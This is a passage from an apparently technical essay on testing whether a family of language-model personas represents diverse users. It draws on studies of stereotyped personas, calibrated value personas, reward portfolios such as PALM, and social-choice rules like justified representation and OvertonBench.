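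The circle is still an easier test than it looks, partly because the prompts supply much of the structure. Each persona champions one value, and together the prompts cover every part of the circle. The newer study also rescales the maps before comparing them, so personas whose values are linked too strongly could still produce a good map. Both studies measure values by questionnaire, which may not predict how a persona replies to a mourner.

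The circle also describes people on average, so a persona family in which everyone followed it closely would leave out U10. A tester should also list the unusual combinations that real people hold, count how often each occurs, and look for personas that share them.

### Stereotyping as a measurement error

Personas built from only a group label may be centred in the wrong place, vary too little within the group, or both.

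A measure of overall spread can miss personas that exaggerate the differences between groups and understate the differences within them. Suppose two equally large groups of people average 4 and 6 on a value axis, with a standard deviation of 2 within each. The variance within groups is 4 and the variance between them is 1, for a total of 5. Suppose the personas for those groups average 3 and 7, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. The within-group variance is then 1 and the between-group variance is 4, so the total is again 5. But group membership explains 20% of the variation among people and 80% among personas. Exaggeration of this size is realistic, since Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models mostly made groups about twice as far apart as they really are.

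Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested both errors in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, using 3,200 American participants and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, played members of each group and answered the same open questions, 100 times per question.

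The researchers then checked whether each model's answers were closer to the group's own or to the outsiders' imitations, using six measures of similarity. When asked what it is like to be a member of the group, models playing people with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The figure was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The effect didn't appear in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

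Wang and colleagues suggest that the training text is the cause. People seldom state their own identity when they write, so text that names a group often comes from people outside it. Replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" in prompts with names typical of Black Americans often brought the answers closer to what members of those groups wrote.

The personas also varied less than real members of the group on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five answer categories across 100 responses. When GPT-4's temperature was raised to 1.4, its text became incoherent but still varied less in meaning than people's responses.

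If the aim is a wide range of answers, demographic labels may be unnecessary. The researchers compared them with political leanings, Myers–Briggs personality types, star signs and short invented profiles full of everyday details. They used three new questions, including one about what harm an app for renting other people's personalities might do. For every model, at least one of the alternatives produced at least as much variety as the demographic labels, and the profiles did best on three of the four models. But star signs can produce variety even though they carry no information about anyone's values, and this part of the study had no human comparison to show whether the answers varied as people's do.

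### Details that the model makes up

Whether adding detail to a label reduces stereotyping depends partly on where the detail comes from. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six open models to generate about a million personas at four levels of detail. The simplest contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from American census data. In the second, a model added facts such as occupation and income. The third included opinions and habits, and in the fourth the model wrote a free description.

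The more of a persona's description a model wrote, the further the simulated opinions moved from real ones. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and played them, the personas built only from census data came closest to the 2024 presidential election result, while those with free-form descriptions voted Democratic in every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted toward the Democrats as the model wrote more, although the models had probably seen those results in training. Personas with more model-written content also gave more progressive answers on topics such as cars and education, but the researchers had no human answers to compare these with.

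Leaving out group labels doesn't prevent this, because a model may supply its own. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked the models to describe the people who had answered them. Women made up 91% of GPT-3.5's personas and 26% of GPT-4o's. About 99% of GPT-4o's personas were White and almost none were conservative. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that covers coldness and disregard for rules, the share of non-binary people among GPT-4o's personas rose from 29% to 89%.

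The questionnaires came from an earlier simulation, so they can't show what a real population should look like. But the differences between models, and GPT-4o's response to one changed trait, must come from the models. A developer who lets a model complete a persona should therefore check the attributes the model filled in.

### Personas built from people's own answers

The alternative is to take the details from real people. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) do this in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They start each persona with one respondent's answers to the ten World Values Survey items behind the two axes in the invented example. A model turns each answer into a sentence beginning with "You", and the ten sentences form the persona. Every persona therefore starts with a combination of values that a real person holds, including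 combinations as unusual as U10's.

The sentences have to rule out things the respondent didn't say. Someone who disapproves of homosexuality may not be conservative in general, and someone who votes may take little interest in politics. Personas predicted other answers less accurately when they were built from sentences without such limits.

Abels and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B, on 35 other questions in ten countries. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the average answers better than a country name or a demographic description did. The improvement was largest for countries that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana. Some of the test questions, such as those on the importance of religion, were close to the original ten questions, which made the task easier. The tests measured only the average and spread of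 answers to each question, so they don't show whether the personas' answers to the new questions correlate with one another as people's do.

There is some evidence that people's own answers help predict individuals too. One study in the review of synthetic survey data added people's survey and interview answers to their personas, which raised accuracy on new questions from 60% to 73%. When the people answered the same questions again, they gave the same answer 80% of the time.

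### Widening the spread afterwards

The value personas' answers still varied too little. Raising the temperature would widen the spread, but on an ordered scale it also pulls the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues correct for this. If the model gives option k, with the value r_k, a probability p_k, the new probability is

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · exp(β r_k)

The temperature T sets the spread, and β is the number that keeps the average unchanged. Here is an invented answer on a scale from 1 to 5, with T = 2.

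| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 1% | 4% | 25% | 49% | 21% | 3.85 | 0.83 |
| Temperature alone | 5% | 10% | 26% | 36% | 23% | 3.62 | 1.10 |
| Temperature with β = 0.20 | 3% | 7% | 22% | 38% | 30% | 3.85 | 1.03 |

The researchers chose T for each question using human answers to all the other questions. Calibration brought the spread much closer to the human spread and, by design, left the predicted averages unchanged.

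The calibrated answers arguably count as part of what the model can do. A persona family includes the methods that produce it, and calibration is a method that a developer can state and repeat. Calibration also worked on questions that weren't used to choose T, which is enough for someone forecasting a survey.

Calibration doesn't help U7, the mourner, because it adjusts probabilities over a fixed list of numbered options, and a letter of condolence has no such list. If no persona replies as U7 would wish, making the same personas' survey answers more varied leaves U7 no better off. For a coverage test, calibration is therefore only a correction to the output.

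Calibration may also add variety that weakens the correlations between questions. If the developer draws each answer separately from its widened distribution, the extra variation on one question is unrelated to the extra variation on the next. This might accidentally improve personas whose answers are too closely correlated, but it would make personas like those in the first table even less like people. The developer can check by recalculating the correlations after calibration. Asking each persona the same questions twice, as Murthy and colleagues did, would show how much of the added spread is noise.

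## Measuring how well each user is served by the closest persona

Coverage and correlations measure how closely personas resemble people, but users care more about whether the replies are good. P5 could have the same position as U7 on both axes and still write condolences that U7 dislikes, because they are six paragraphs long or quote another church's prayers. A user may also be content with a distant persona if the two differ on something the user hardly cares about.

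The shortfall measures this directly. If sᵢ(y) is user i's satisfaction with behaviour y, and the user can choose among personas p₁ to p_M, then

shortfall of user i = maxᵧ sᵢ(y) − maxⱼ sᵢ(pⱼ)

The first term is the user's satisfaction with the best possible behaviour, and the second is their satisfaction with the best available persona. If U7 would rate the best possible condolence 10, P5's condolence 8, and every other persona's condolence 4 or less, then U7's shortfall is 2 with P5 and at least 6 without it. Unlike the steerability gap, the shortfall assumes that the user finds the persona that suits them best.

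### Average, worst case and share satisfied

In the invented example, we can treat a reply's distance from the user's own position as loss. The best possible reply is at that position, and each point of distance from it lowers the user's satisfaction by one unit.

| Summary | P1 to P4 | P5 replaces P3 | P5 replaces P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shortfall | 1.98 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| Worst shortfall | 5.39 | 5.66 | 5.39 |
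| Users with a shortfall of 1.5 or less | 60% | 90% | 90% |

Replacing P3 with P5 nearly halves the mean, because U7, U8 and U9 each gain between 2.6 and 4.2 points. But P3 was U10's closest persona, so U10 loses 0.27 points. A developer who looked only at the worst case would reject the swap, leaving three people without a suitable persona to spare one person a small loss. In a real survey, the worst-off respondent might also be someone who clicked at random. The average shortfall of the worst-off 5% is less sensitive to any one respondent.

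The mean has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a large loss to one user. After the swap, U10 accounts for more than half of the total shortfall, but a mean of 1.07 could also come from a mild loss spread over everyone. The share of satisfied users doesn't depend on the size of the loss, and would stay at 90% even if U10 were twice as far from the closest persona.

Reporting all three makes sense, partly because the best choice may be clear only when they are shown together. Replacing P2 instead of P3 keeps U10's closest persona, worsens the mean by only 0.07, and leaves the worst case unchanged.

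Shortfalls based on real ratings are also hard to compare between people, because people use rating scales differently. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses a score that avoids this problem. The model offers k replies, and the score is the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers at least one of them to a rival model's reply. Even a model that picks replies at random would please everyone if k were large enough, so it is more useful to measure how quickly the score rises with k. For a persona family, k could be the number of personas offered, and the rival could be the model's default.

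### Choosing personas as a committee

Suppose the developer can maintain only two of the five personas. P4 has the lowest mean shortfall on its own, at 3.24, and P3 has the second lowest, at 3.36. Together, their mean shortfall is 2.45. The best pair is P2 and P5, at 1.68, although P5 is the worst of the five on its own. This pair also has a lower mean shortfall than P1 to P4 together.

Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, has a rule for choosing sets like this. Chamberlin and Courant (1983), in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, studied it as a way to elect a representative body. Each voter counts only their favourite member of the chosen set S, so the rule picks the k candidates that maximise

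Σᵢ max over j in S of sᵢ(j)

Adding a second persona that suits U1 as well as the first does not raise this total, but adding the first persona that suits U7 raises it a lot.

*The Chamberlin-Courant Rule and the k-Scoring Rules* (Diss, Kamwa and Tlidi, 2018) explains that the Chamberlin-Courant rule combines proportional representation with the Borda rule, which gives points by rank. With five candidates, a voter's favourite gets four points and their last choice gets none. Ranks avoid the problem of different rating scales, but they don't show how poor a favourite can be. U10 ranks P3 first, so any set containing P3 gets the maximum score from U10, even though P3 is 5.39 points away. Satisfaction scores are therefore more informative than ranks for a coverage test.

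Chatbot training is usually closer to electing a single winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that fitting one Bradley–Terry reward to everyone's comparisons behaves like the Borda rule. This rule tends to favour a compromise, much as P4 wins when the developer can keep only one persona.

Checking every possible set soon becomes impractical, since 100 candidates can form about 75 million sets of five. A common shortcut is to add one persona at a time, choosing the one that helps most at each step. In the example, this picks P4 first and then P1 or P2, for a mean of 2.15 instead of 1.68. Matching each user to the closest persona also lets any number of users share one. Software can handle this, but it doesn't settle whether larger groups deserve proportionally more personas.

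### Covering every trade-off between rewards

The Chamberlin–Courant rule needs a list of candidates, but a developer can train an unlimited number of models. Research on multi-objective learning narrows the problem by describing each user with weights on a fixed set of reward functions, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. A coverage set is a set of models that includes a best model for every weighting.

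*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that takes less training than the obvious one of training a separate model for each of many weightings. Rame and colleagues trained one model per reward, all from the same starting point, and then averaged the models' parameters in whatever proportions a user wanted. The averaged models offered slightly worse trade-offs than separately trained ones on one summarisation dataset, and slightly better ones on another. The paper also proves that some mixture is optimal for a user, provided that the mixtures include the best achievable trade-offs and that the user's own reward is a weighted sum of the given rewards.

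Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, ask how few models are enough. Their algorithm, PALM, builds a portfolio with a nearly optimal model for every weighting. The weights w₁ to w_d can't be negative and add up to 1. A model π then scores

J_w(π) = Σ wᵢ rᵢ(π) − f(π)

where rᵢ(π) is its average on reward i and f(π) is an optional penalty for moving away from the starting model.

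PALM begins with a grid of weightings whose steps grow with the weight, from a small value α to α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)², and so on up to 1. With even steps of 0.1, someone who put 5% of their weight on a reward would be treated as putting either nothing or 10% on it. PALM then rescales each combination so that the weights add up to 1.

The search then trains a new model only where the existing ones might not be good enough. Suppose one reward scores religious comfort, another scores practical advice, there is no penalty, and the developer accepts a loss of up to 10%. Model A, trained only for comfort, averages 0.9 on comfort and 0.3 on advice. Model B, trained only for advice, averages 0.4 on comfort and 0.8 on advice. Both models score 0.6 when the two rewards are weighted equally.

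PALM can work out how much better another model could do before training it. At equal weights, a model's score is the average of its two rewards. No model gets more than 0.9 on the first reward or 0.8 on the second, so no model can score above 0.85. The current score of 0.6 is far below that, so PALM trains model C at equal weights. If C averages 0.75 on the first reward and 0.7 on the second, it scores 0.725.

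At a weighting of 75% comfort and 25% advice, the limit is now halfway between 0.9 and 0.725, or about 0.81. Model A scores 0.75, which is within 10% of the limit, so PALM doesn't need to train a model there. It doesn't need one at 25% comfort and 75% advice either, because the limit there is about 0.76 and C scores 0.71. Three trained models are enough for these five weightings.

Finally, PALM prunes the portfolio by removing models whose weightings the others already cover.

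### The guarantee and the experiments

PALM's guarantee applies to every weighting, including those between grid points. The best model in the portfolio scores at least

(1 − ε) × (best possible score) − δ

with ε ≤ 2μ and δ ≤ 3dαR + 2μF. Here R is the largest total reward that any model can earn, ignoring signs, and F is the largest penalty. The portfolio contains at most

d × (2 + (6/μ) ln(1/α))^(d−1)

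models. For two rewards and no penalty, setting μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01 limits the loss to 10% of the best score plus 6% of R. The size bound is then 2 × (2 + 120 × 4.605), or 1,109 models. With four rewards, the bound is about 680 million.

Kim and colleagues needed far fewer in practice. For each task, the table shows the largest portfolio and the biggest loss on any test weighting, as a percentage of what a model trained or configured for that weighting achieved.

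| Task | Rewards | Grid points | Models obtained in the search | Portfolio size | Worst loss with PALM | Worst loss with evenly spaced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, helpful maths answers | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| HelpSteer, a set of general requests | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

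The comparison somewhat favours PALM, because it obtained more models than it kept, while the evenly spaced method used every model it obtained. An even grid usually still did worse when the researchers gave it the same search and pruning. All the models were small, and for the safety and assistant tasks PALM combined existing models' outputs instead of training new ones.

The measured losses are better evidence than the theorem, which guarantees almost nothing at the coarse grid settings used for HelpSteer. At those settings, the proof allows a loss of at least 40% of the best score plus 72% of R.

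One example also shows why weights are a poor guide to behaviour. The researchers asked models from the safety task whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The model with all the weight on one reward replied that it depends on your perspective. The model with all the weight on the other replied no, and the equally weighted model gave nearly the same text. But a 70–30 mixture said that killing rabbits for fun is generally considered wrong. This is a single prompt, but a developer couldn't have predicted the mixture's answer from the two extremes.

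### What the weights leave out

PALM covers every weighting of the rewards it receives, but those weightings don't capture nearly all human preferences. Suppose the only rewards are clarity and warmth, and a secular and a religious condolence score equally on both. Every weighting then ranks the two replies equally, so a portfolio that always gives the secular reply has no measured loss, and U7 cannot show up in the results.

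The HelpSteer experiment partly tested this. Kim and colleagues built portfolios using four of 19 rewards, scored them on weightings of all 19, and found only a moderate drop in quality. But most of the weightings that included the other 15 rewards came from a distribution in which the largest weight averages only about 19%, so few of them represented people who care most about a reward not used to build the portfolio. The 19 rewards also overlap considerably, and the test leaves out any value that none of them measures.

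Because weights can't be negative, they also can't represent someone who wants less of what a reward scores highly. A reward for detailed replies can't represent a mourner who wants two sentences unless the developer adds another reward for brevity.

Weighted sums also handle people who need two things at once badly. U10 wants a condolence that speaks of faith and also respects their autonomy. Suppose three replies get these scores:

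| Reply | Faith | Autonomy | Score at equal weights | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If U10 judges a reply by the lower of its two rewards, C is the best. But no weighting of the rewards selects C, because either A or B always scores at least 5. A model that chose A or B with equal probability would average 5 on both rewards and look ideal for U10, even though every reply would fail that user.

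Even with a complete set of rewards, PALM can understate a user's loss, because it compares each portfolio with the best models that the chosen training method can produce. If that method fails for a user's reward, the benchmark is too low. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) shows that training can fail in this way, using simulated robots and scripted users who preferred different speeds and styles of movement. The paper's method starts with the rewards that are easy to train on and uses the resulting policies as starting points for harder ones. Each user then gets the stored policy that suits them best. Average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the strongest alternative, and much of the gain went to users whom ordinary training had served badly. Simulated robots are very different from chatbots, but developers should still check whether the users with large shortfalls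 have rewards that are hard to train on.

A developer can test whether weighted sums of the rewards are adequate by fitting weights to half of each user's choices and using them to predict the other half. If no weighting predicts a user's choices well, even though the user chooses consistently when asked again, the rewards are missing something that matters to that user.

### Which trade-offs need a setting

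A portfolio is unnecessary if one model can satisfy everyone. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tried to predict when that is possible. They paired helpfulness with other objectives. Before training for the trade-off, they measured the conflict rate, which is how often the two objectives favour different replies in the training data. They also measured the correlation, which is whether the starting model's more helpful replies also score higher on the other objective. They then trained models at several weightings of the two objectives and checked whether both improved.

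| Objective paired with helpfulness | Data | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weightings at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| Longer replies | HelpSteer | −0.16 | 23% | 1 |
| Shorter replies | HelpSteer | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 0.85 | 18% | None |
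| Following instructions | UltraFeedback | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The measurements worked well for HelpSteer, where people had scored the replies. One model could be both more helpful and more correct, but balancing helpfulness against brevity required an adjustable setting. For UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the replies, the high correlations wrongly suggested that both objectives would improve.

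That failure may be due more to the replies than to the objectives. The UltraFeedback models wrote replies of up to about 970 words and repeated themselves heavily. When Tsoi and Dönmez limited repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, which fits the predictions better. They can't tell whether the replies improved or the scoring model just penalizes repetition.

They also tested two ways of serving a new weighting without more training. One used the trained model with the nearest weighting, and the other averaged the parameters of the two models with weightings on either side of the new one. Averaging came closer overall to a model trained for that weighting, but neither method matched it reliably. These results come from 7-billion-parameter models, each trained only once.

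The conflict rate would be easy to adapt to groups of users by counting how often their choices differ. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, U1 and U7 would disagree about the secular and faith-affirming replies 91% of the time, compared with 9% for U1 and U2. A religious setting would therefore be worth offering, but separate settings for U1 and U2 would make little difference on this question.

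### Matching a population without matching anyone in it

Small sets of personas can also be used to reproduce a population's survey results. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, generated up to 300 prompted personas per survey, favouring kinds of prompt that produced varied answers. They then used a regression to weight the personas so that their combined answers matched the real ones. The regression gives most personas a weight of zero if the others are enough to match the survey results, and in one run on trust in science it kept 58 of 300.

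Across 14 American surveys, the mean squared error on new questions was 0.014, which corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points in the share choosing each option. With the same weighting method, the error was 0.025 for personas generated from the survey topic alone and 0.029 for demographic personas from the PERSONA collection. In a test on one survey, using a simple average of the personas instead of the weights raised the error from 0.009 to 0.033.

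The method also worked in other places, with errors of 0.015 for the United States, 0.014 for Great Britain and 0.024 for Hong Kong on the World Values Survey. Personas made for the United States and reweighted to match Hong Kong did better on average than personas made for Hong Kong. But on the questions where the two populations differed most, the personas made for Hong Kong did better more often.

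These results measure density and are of little use for measuring anyone's shortfall. A weighted set can match a population whenever the real averages lie between the personas' answers. For example, an equal mix of P1, at (8,8), and P5, at (2,2), averages (5,5), which is U5's position. But U5 is 4.2 points from both personas, so either would serve U5 poorly, just as each reply in the coin toss between A and B was wrong even though the average looked right.

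### Letting users judge

All these calculations estimate satisfaction from positions, rewards or survey answers. The most direct check is to let users compare replies without knowing where they came from.

Each participant first answers enough questions for the developer to match them with a persona. They then write a new request and see three replies, one from the matched persona, one from the default and one written for them by a skilled writer. The writer first reads the participant's earlier answers and, ideally, asks them what they would want. The replies should be of similar length and appear in random order. Participants rate each one, choose a favourite, and can say that none is acceptable.

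The specially written reply stands in for the best possible one, so the difference between its rating and the persona's rating estimates the shortfall. If user U7 rates the default's reply 3, persona P5's reply 7 and the written reply 9, the shortfall is 2 points, and P5 has closed 4 of the 6 points between the default and the written reply. If participants often prefer the persona's reply to the written one, the written replies aren't good enough and the test underestimates the shortfall.

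A fourth reply, from a randomly chosen persona, would show whether the matching helps or whether people just like a change from the default. Some participants could also try every persona and pick the one they like best. If they rate it much higher than the one the developer matched them with, the family is adequate and the problem is the matching.

Researchers again need to recruit extra participants from small groups. If only 40 of 400 participants resemble U7, the estimated share of them who prefer the persona to the default has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

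Some participants should also continue the conversation for ten turns and then rate the persona again, since a model can drift from its persona over time. The developer should ask participants a few days later whether the replies helped, because a mourner may prefer a flattering reply in a blind comparison even if it doesn't help much.

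## Testing whether groups of users are represented in proportion to their size

A 90% satisfaction rate is the same whether the other 10% are people with nothing in common or members of one congregation who all want the same thing. The congregation has the stronger complaint, because one extra persona could help all its members. Voting theory offers a test for this kind of complaint.

### When a group has a claim

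Justified representation is a rule for committee elections in which voters can approve as many candidates as they like. If a developer chooses k personas for n users, each persona's equal share is n/k users. The rule requires that if at least n/k users approve the same available persona, at least one of them must approve a persona the developer chose.

A developer can easily check this with a list of the available personas. For each persona left out, the developer counts the users who approve of it but of none of the chosen personas. If any count is at least n/k, the chosen set fails the test.

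Suppose the developer in the invented example can offer four personas, and that users approve any persona within a distance of 1.5.

| Persona | Users who approve it |
|---|---|
| P1 (8,8) | U1, U2, U3, U4 |
| P2 (7,7) | U1, U2, U3, U4 |
| P3 (6,7) | U3, U4, U6 |
| P4 (5,5) | U5, U6 |
| P5 (2,2) | U7, U8, U9 |

With ten users and four personas, n/k is 2.5, so a group of three users is large enough to claim representation. U7, U8 and U9 all approve P5, and none of them approves P1, P2, P3 or P4, so a set of those four personas fails the test. The set passes if P5 replaces P3.

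This assumes that P5 is reachable. If no prompt or fine-tuning reliably produces it, nobody has a claim to it, and P1 to P4 pass even though U7, U8 and U9 are served as badly as before. Justified representation therefore tests how well the developer chose from the reachable set, not whether that set was good enough. A developer who reports a pass should also report coverage.

U10 has no claim in either case. Even if a persona at (1,9) were available, U10 wouldn't have a claim, because one user is fewer than the required 2.5. The test deliberately sets a minimum group size, since four personas can't give each of ten people their own. If the developer could offer ten personas, n/k would be 1, and U10 would have a claim to any reachable persona they approved.

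The rule is also quite weak, because it requires only one member of a group to be satisfied. Suppose the developer replaces P3 with a persona at (2,4) rather than with P5. U8 approves it, but U7 and U9 don't. The choice passes, although U7 and U9 still approve none of the available personas and would both have approved P5.

The result also depends on how approval is defined. Suppose users approve every persona within a certain distance of them. P1 to P4 fail the test if that distance is between 1 and 3.6. Below 1, they pass because U7 is the only user who approves P5. Above 3.6, they pass because U8 and U9 approve P4. A very strict definition of approval can therefore make the test easier to pass, which is a good reason to ask users directly whether a persona's replies are acceptable to them.

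### Balanced groups

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter rule with no fixed standard of approval. People score the options, and the rule must hold whichever score is used as the cutoff for approval.

Their rule, balanced justified representation, matches each person to one chosen option, with n/k people per option, rounded up or down. The choice passes if some matching of this kind leaves no group with a justified complaint. A group has one if it contains at least n/k people and there is an option α and a score θ such that

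- every member gives α a score of at least θ, and
- every member gives their own matched option a score below θ.

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel with the same main title, explains why the balance matters. Suppose nine people hold one opinion, one person holds the opposite, and a summary gives each opinion one sentence. The summary satisfies the unbalanced rule because nobody is left out, but a reader would think the group was evenly divided. The balanced rule requires nine-tenths of the summary to go to the majority.

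Users can share a persona, so a menu of two personas could serve those ten people well. The unbalanced rule therefore suits a menu, while the balanced rule suits a single answer that has to fit several views into limited space.

### Letting a model write the options

People comparing replies can choose only from the replies they see, and groups of users can claim only personas that are already on a list. In generative social choice, a language model writes new options. Fish and colleagues use it to summarise public opinion in a few statements, each expressing a complete view.

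The method uses two kinds of query. One predicts how a given person would score a given statement. The other generates a new statement for a set of people, with the goal of making the r-th highest score among them as high as possible. If r is 20, for example, the query maximizes the score from the twentieth most enthusiastic person.

The process sets r to n/k and obtains a statement. It assigns that statement to the n/k people who score it highest, removes them, and repeats with the rest.

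If both queries worked perfectly, the result would always satisfy the balanced rule. Suppose n/k people would all give some unwritten statement at least 8 out of 10. When the process came to assign a statement to the first of them, none of the group had a statement yet, so a statement with n/k scores of at least 8 was possible. The model's statement must have done at least as well, so this first person got a statement they scored 8 or higher, and the group has no justified complaint.

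To test the method with a real model, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion policy and produced five statements from the answers. They then surveyed 100 other residents and matched equal numbers to each statement. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

This result is fairly convincing because the study used new participants, but the margin of error is about seven percentage points and the study covered one topic in one country. The result also doesn't prove that the statements satisfied the balanced rule, because twenty of the participants might all have preferred a statement that the model never wrote.

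### Options with different costs

Boehmer and colleagues allow statements of different lengths. If there are n people and the summary can have B words, a group needs at least c × n/B members to claim a statement of c words. With 100 people and a 100-word limit, a group needs at least 20 members to claim a 20-word statement.

Personas can also differ in cost. Suppose the developer has a budget of four units, a prompted persona costs one unit, and P5 needs fine-tuning that costs two. A group then needs 2 × 10/4 = 5 users to have a claim to P5, so the three users U7, U8 and U9 no longer have one. Whether this is fair is debatable, because a group whose values are harder to bring out needs more members to get the same service.

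The sequel also proves that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model answers queries less accurately. Boehmer and colleagues used GPT-4o to summarise drug reviews and proposals for improving a city. On all four datasets, their method beat four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality. However, a language model estimated the satisfaction, so these results are weaker evidence than the abortion survey.

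### Proving that nobody has a claim

It is much easier to show that a choice fails than that it passes. For a given matching, one new option and n/k people with a justified complaint are enough to show a failure, but showing a pass requires ruling out every option that anyone could write.

Fish and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. Unless people's preferences follow some pattern, a process that guarantees the balanced rule needs either exponentially many queries or a single query covering a number of people proportional to the population. A model can read the opinions of 100 people at once, but not 100 million. If preferences are simple enough (technically, if they have finite VC dimension), random samples of people give the same guarantee with high probability, and the samples needn't grow with the population.

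Nobody knows whether people's preferences between personas are that simple. A developer can still look for failures by gathering the users who approve of none of the chosen personas, grouping those who seem alike, and trying to build a persona for each group of at least n/k users. If these attempts fail, the developer should report only that no group had a claim to any of the personas tried, and state how many personas it tried and how it built them.

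### Matching the split on each pair of replies

Developers can also aim for proportionality earlier, when they turn people's choices into reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of weighted reward functions instead of one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two replies, the share of the total weight on reward functions that favour the first reply equals the share of people who favour it. If 30% of people prefer the faith-affirming condolence to the secular one, reward functions with 30% of the total weight should prefer it too.

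Perfect calibration is too much to ask, so the definition allows an error of ε:

average of (share of reward functions − share of people)² ≤ ε

An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε. In a simple version of the argument, we draw k people at random and use each person's preferences as a reward function. If a share p of the population prefers a reply, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, this bound is 0.01. At least one set of 25 people must do as well as the average set, regardless of the size of the population or the number of replies.

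Finding a good set is harder than proving that one exists. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt with exact percentages for every pair of replies, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP. In practice, Halpern and colleagues add reward functions one at a time and train each to reduce the remaining error. The resulting sets were better calibrated than the best possible single reward function, but this is a weak baseline because a single function has to assign 100% to one reply in every pair.

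Pairwise calibration measures density, but it can't show whether the reward functions correspond to real groups. For example, two populations could rank a religious, a neutral and a secular condolence differently.

| Population | Half of the people, best to worst | The other half, best to worst | Nobody's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Religious, neutral, secular | Secular, neutral, religious | Neutral |
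| B | Neutral, religious, secular | Secular, religious, neutral | Religious |

In both populations, every pair of condolences splits people 50–50. If the developer can offer two condolences, population A should get the religious and the secular one, and population B the neutral and the secular one. The developer can't tell from pooled votes, however many there are, which population they have. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many populations can produce the same percentages, so they aim for any calibrated set and don't try to recover the groups.

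A test of justified representation requires knowing which approvals came from the same person, so developers should store each vote with an anonymous identifier for the participant. Ignoring who cast each vote makes sense for training, because people's preferences change with the context and people with the same demographic traits often disagree.

A calibrated set may also include reward functions that most people would find extreme. Halpern and colleagues show that one can remove those that disagree most with the population, though this worsens calibration. Their theorem limits the damage only loosely. In one setting it allows, the typical gap could rise from 10 percentage points to 60. The procedure identifies outliers by how often they disagree with other people, so it could remove U10 for being unusual as readily as U11 for despising a minority.

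### Asking people whether an answer represents them

The tests described so far need scores or approvals for many options. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertonBench, which tests a single answer by asking the people who hold each view whether it represents them.

The researchers recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were political and 45, such as whether there is life after death, came from PRISM. Each participant took three questions and, for each one, wrote their own view, rated answers from eight models, and voted on at least ten views written by others.

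A clustering program used these votes to group people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and it set the number of groups for each question. The political questions had 9.6 groups on average and the others had 7.1. A group counted as represented by an answer if its members rated it at least 4 on average, where 4 means "mostly represented" and 5 means "fully represented".

The table shows scores adjusted for differences between questions, except for the pooled answers and the two baselines.

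| Answers | Share of groups represented | The same, weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3, the best model | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| All eight models' answers pooled | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Baseline: one group per question | 0.17 | |
| Baseline: only the largest group | | 0.52 |

A typical answer represented about two in five groups. Only DeepSeek V3 had a higher weighted score than an imaginary answer that represented just the largest group on each question.

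The pooled result is the most relevant to a persona family because it counts a group as represented if any of the eight answers represents it. Eight personas that differed as much as these eight models would still miss almost a third of the groups. But the models weren't designed to differ, so a developer who chose personas for their differences could probably represent more groups.

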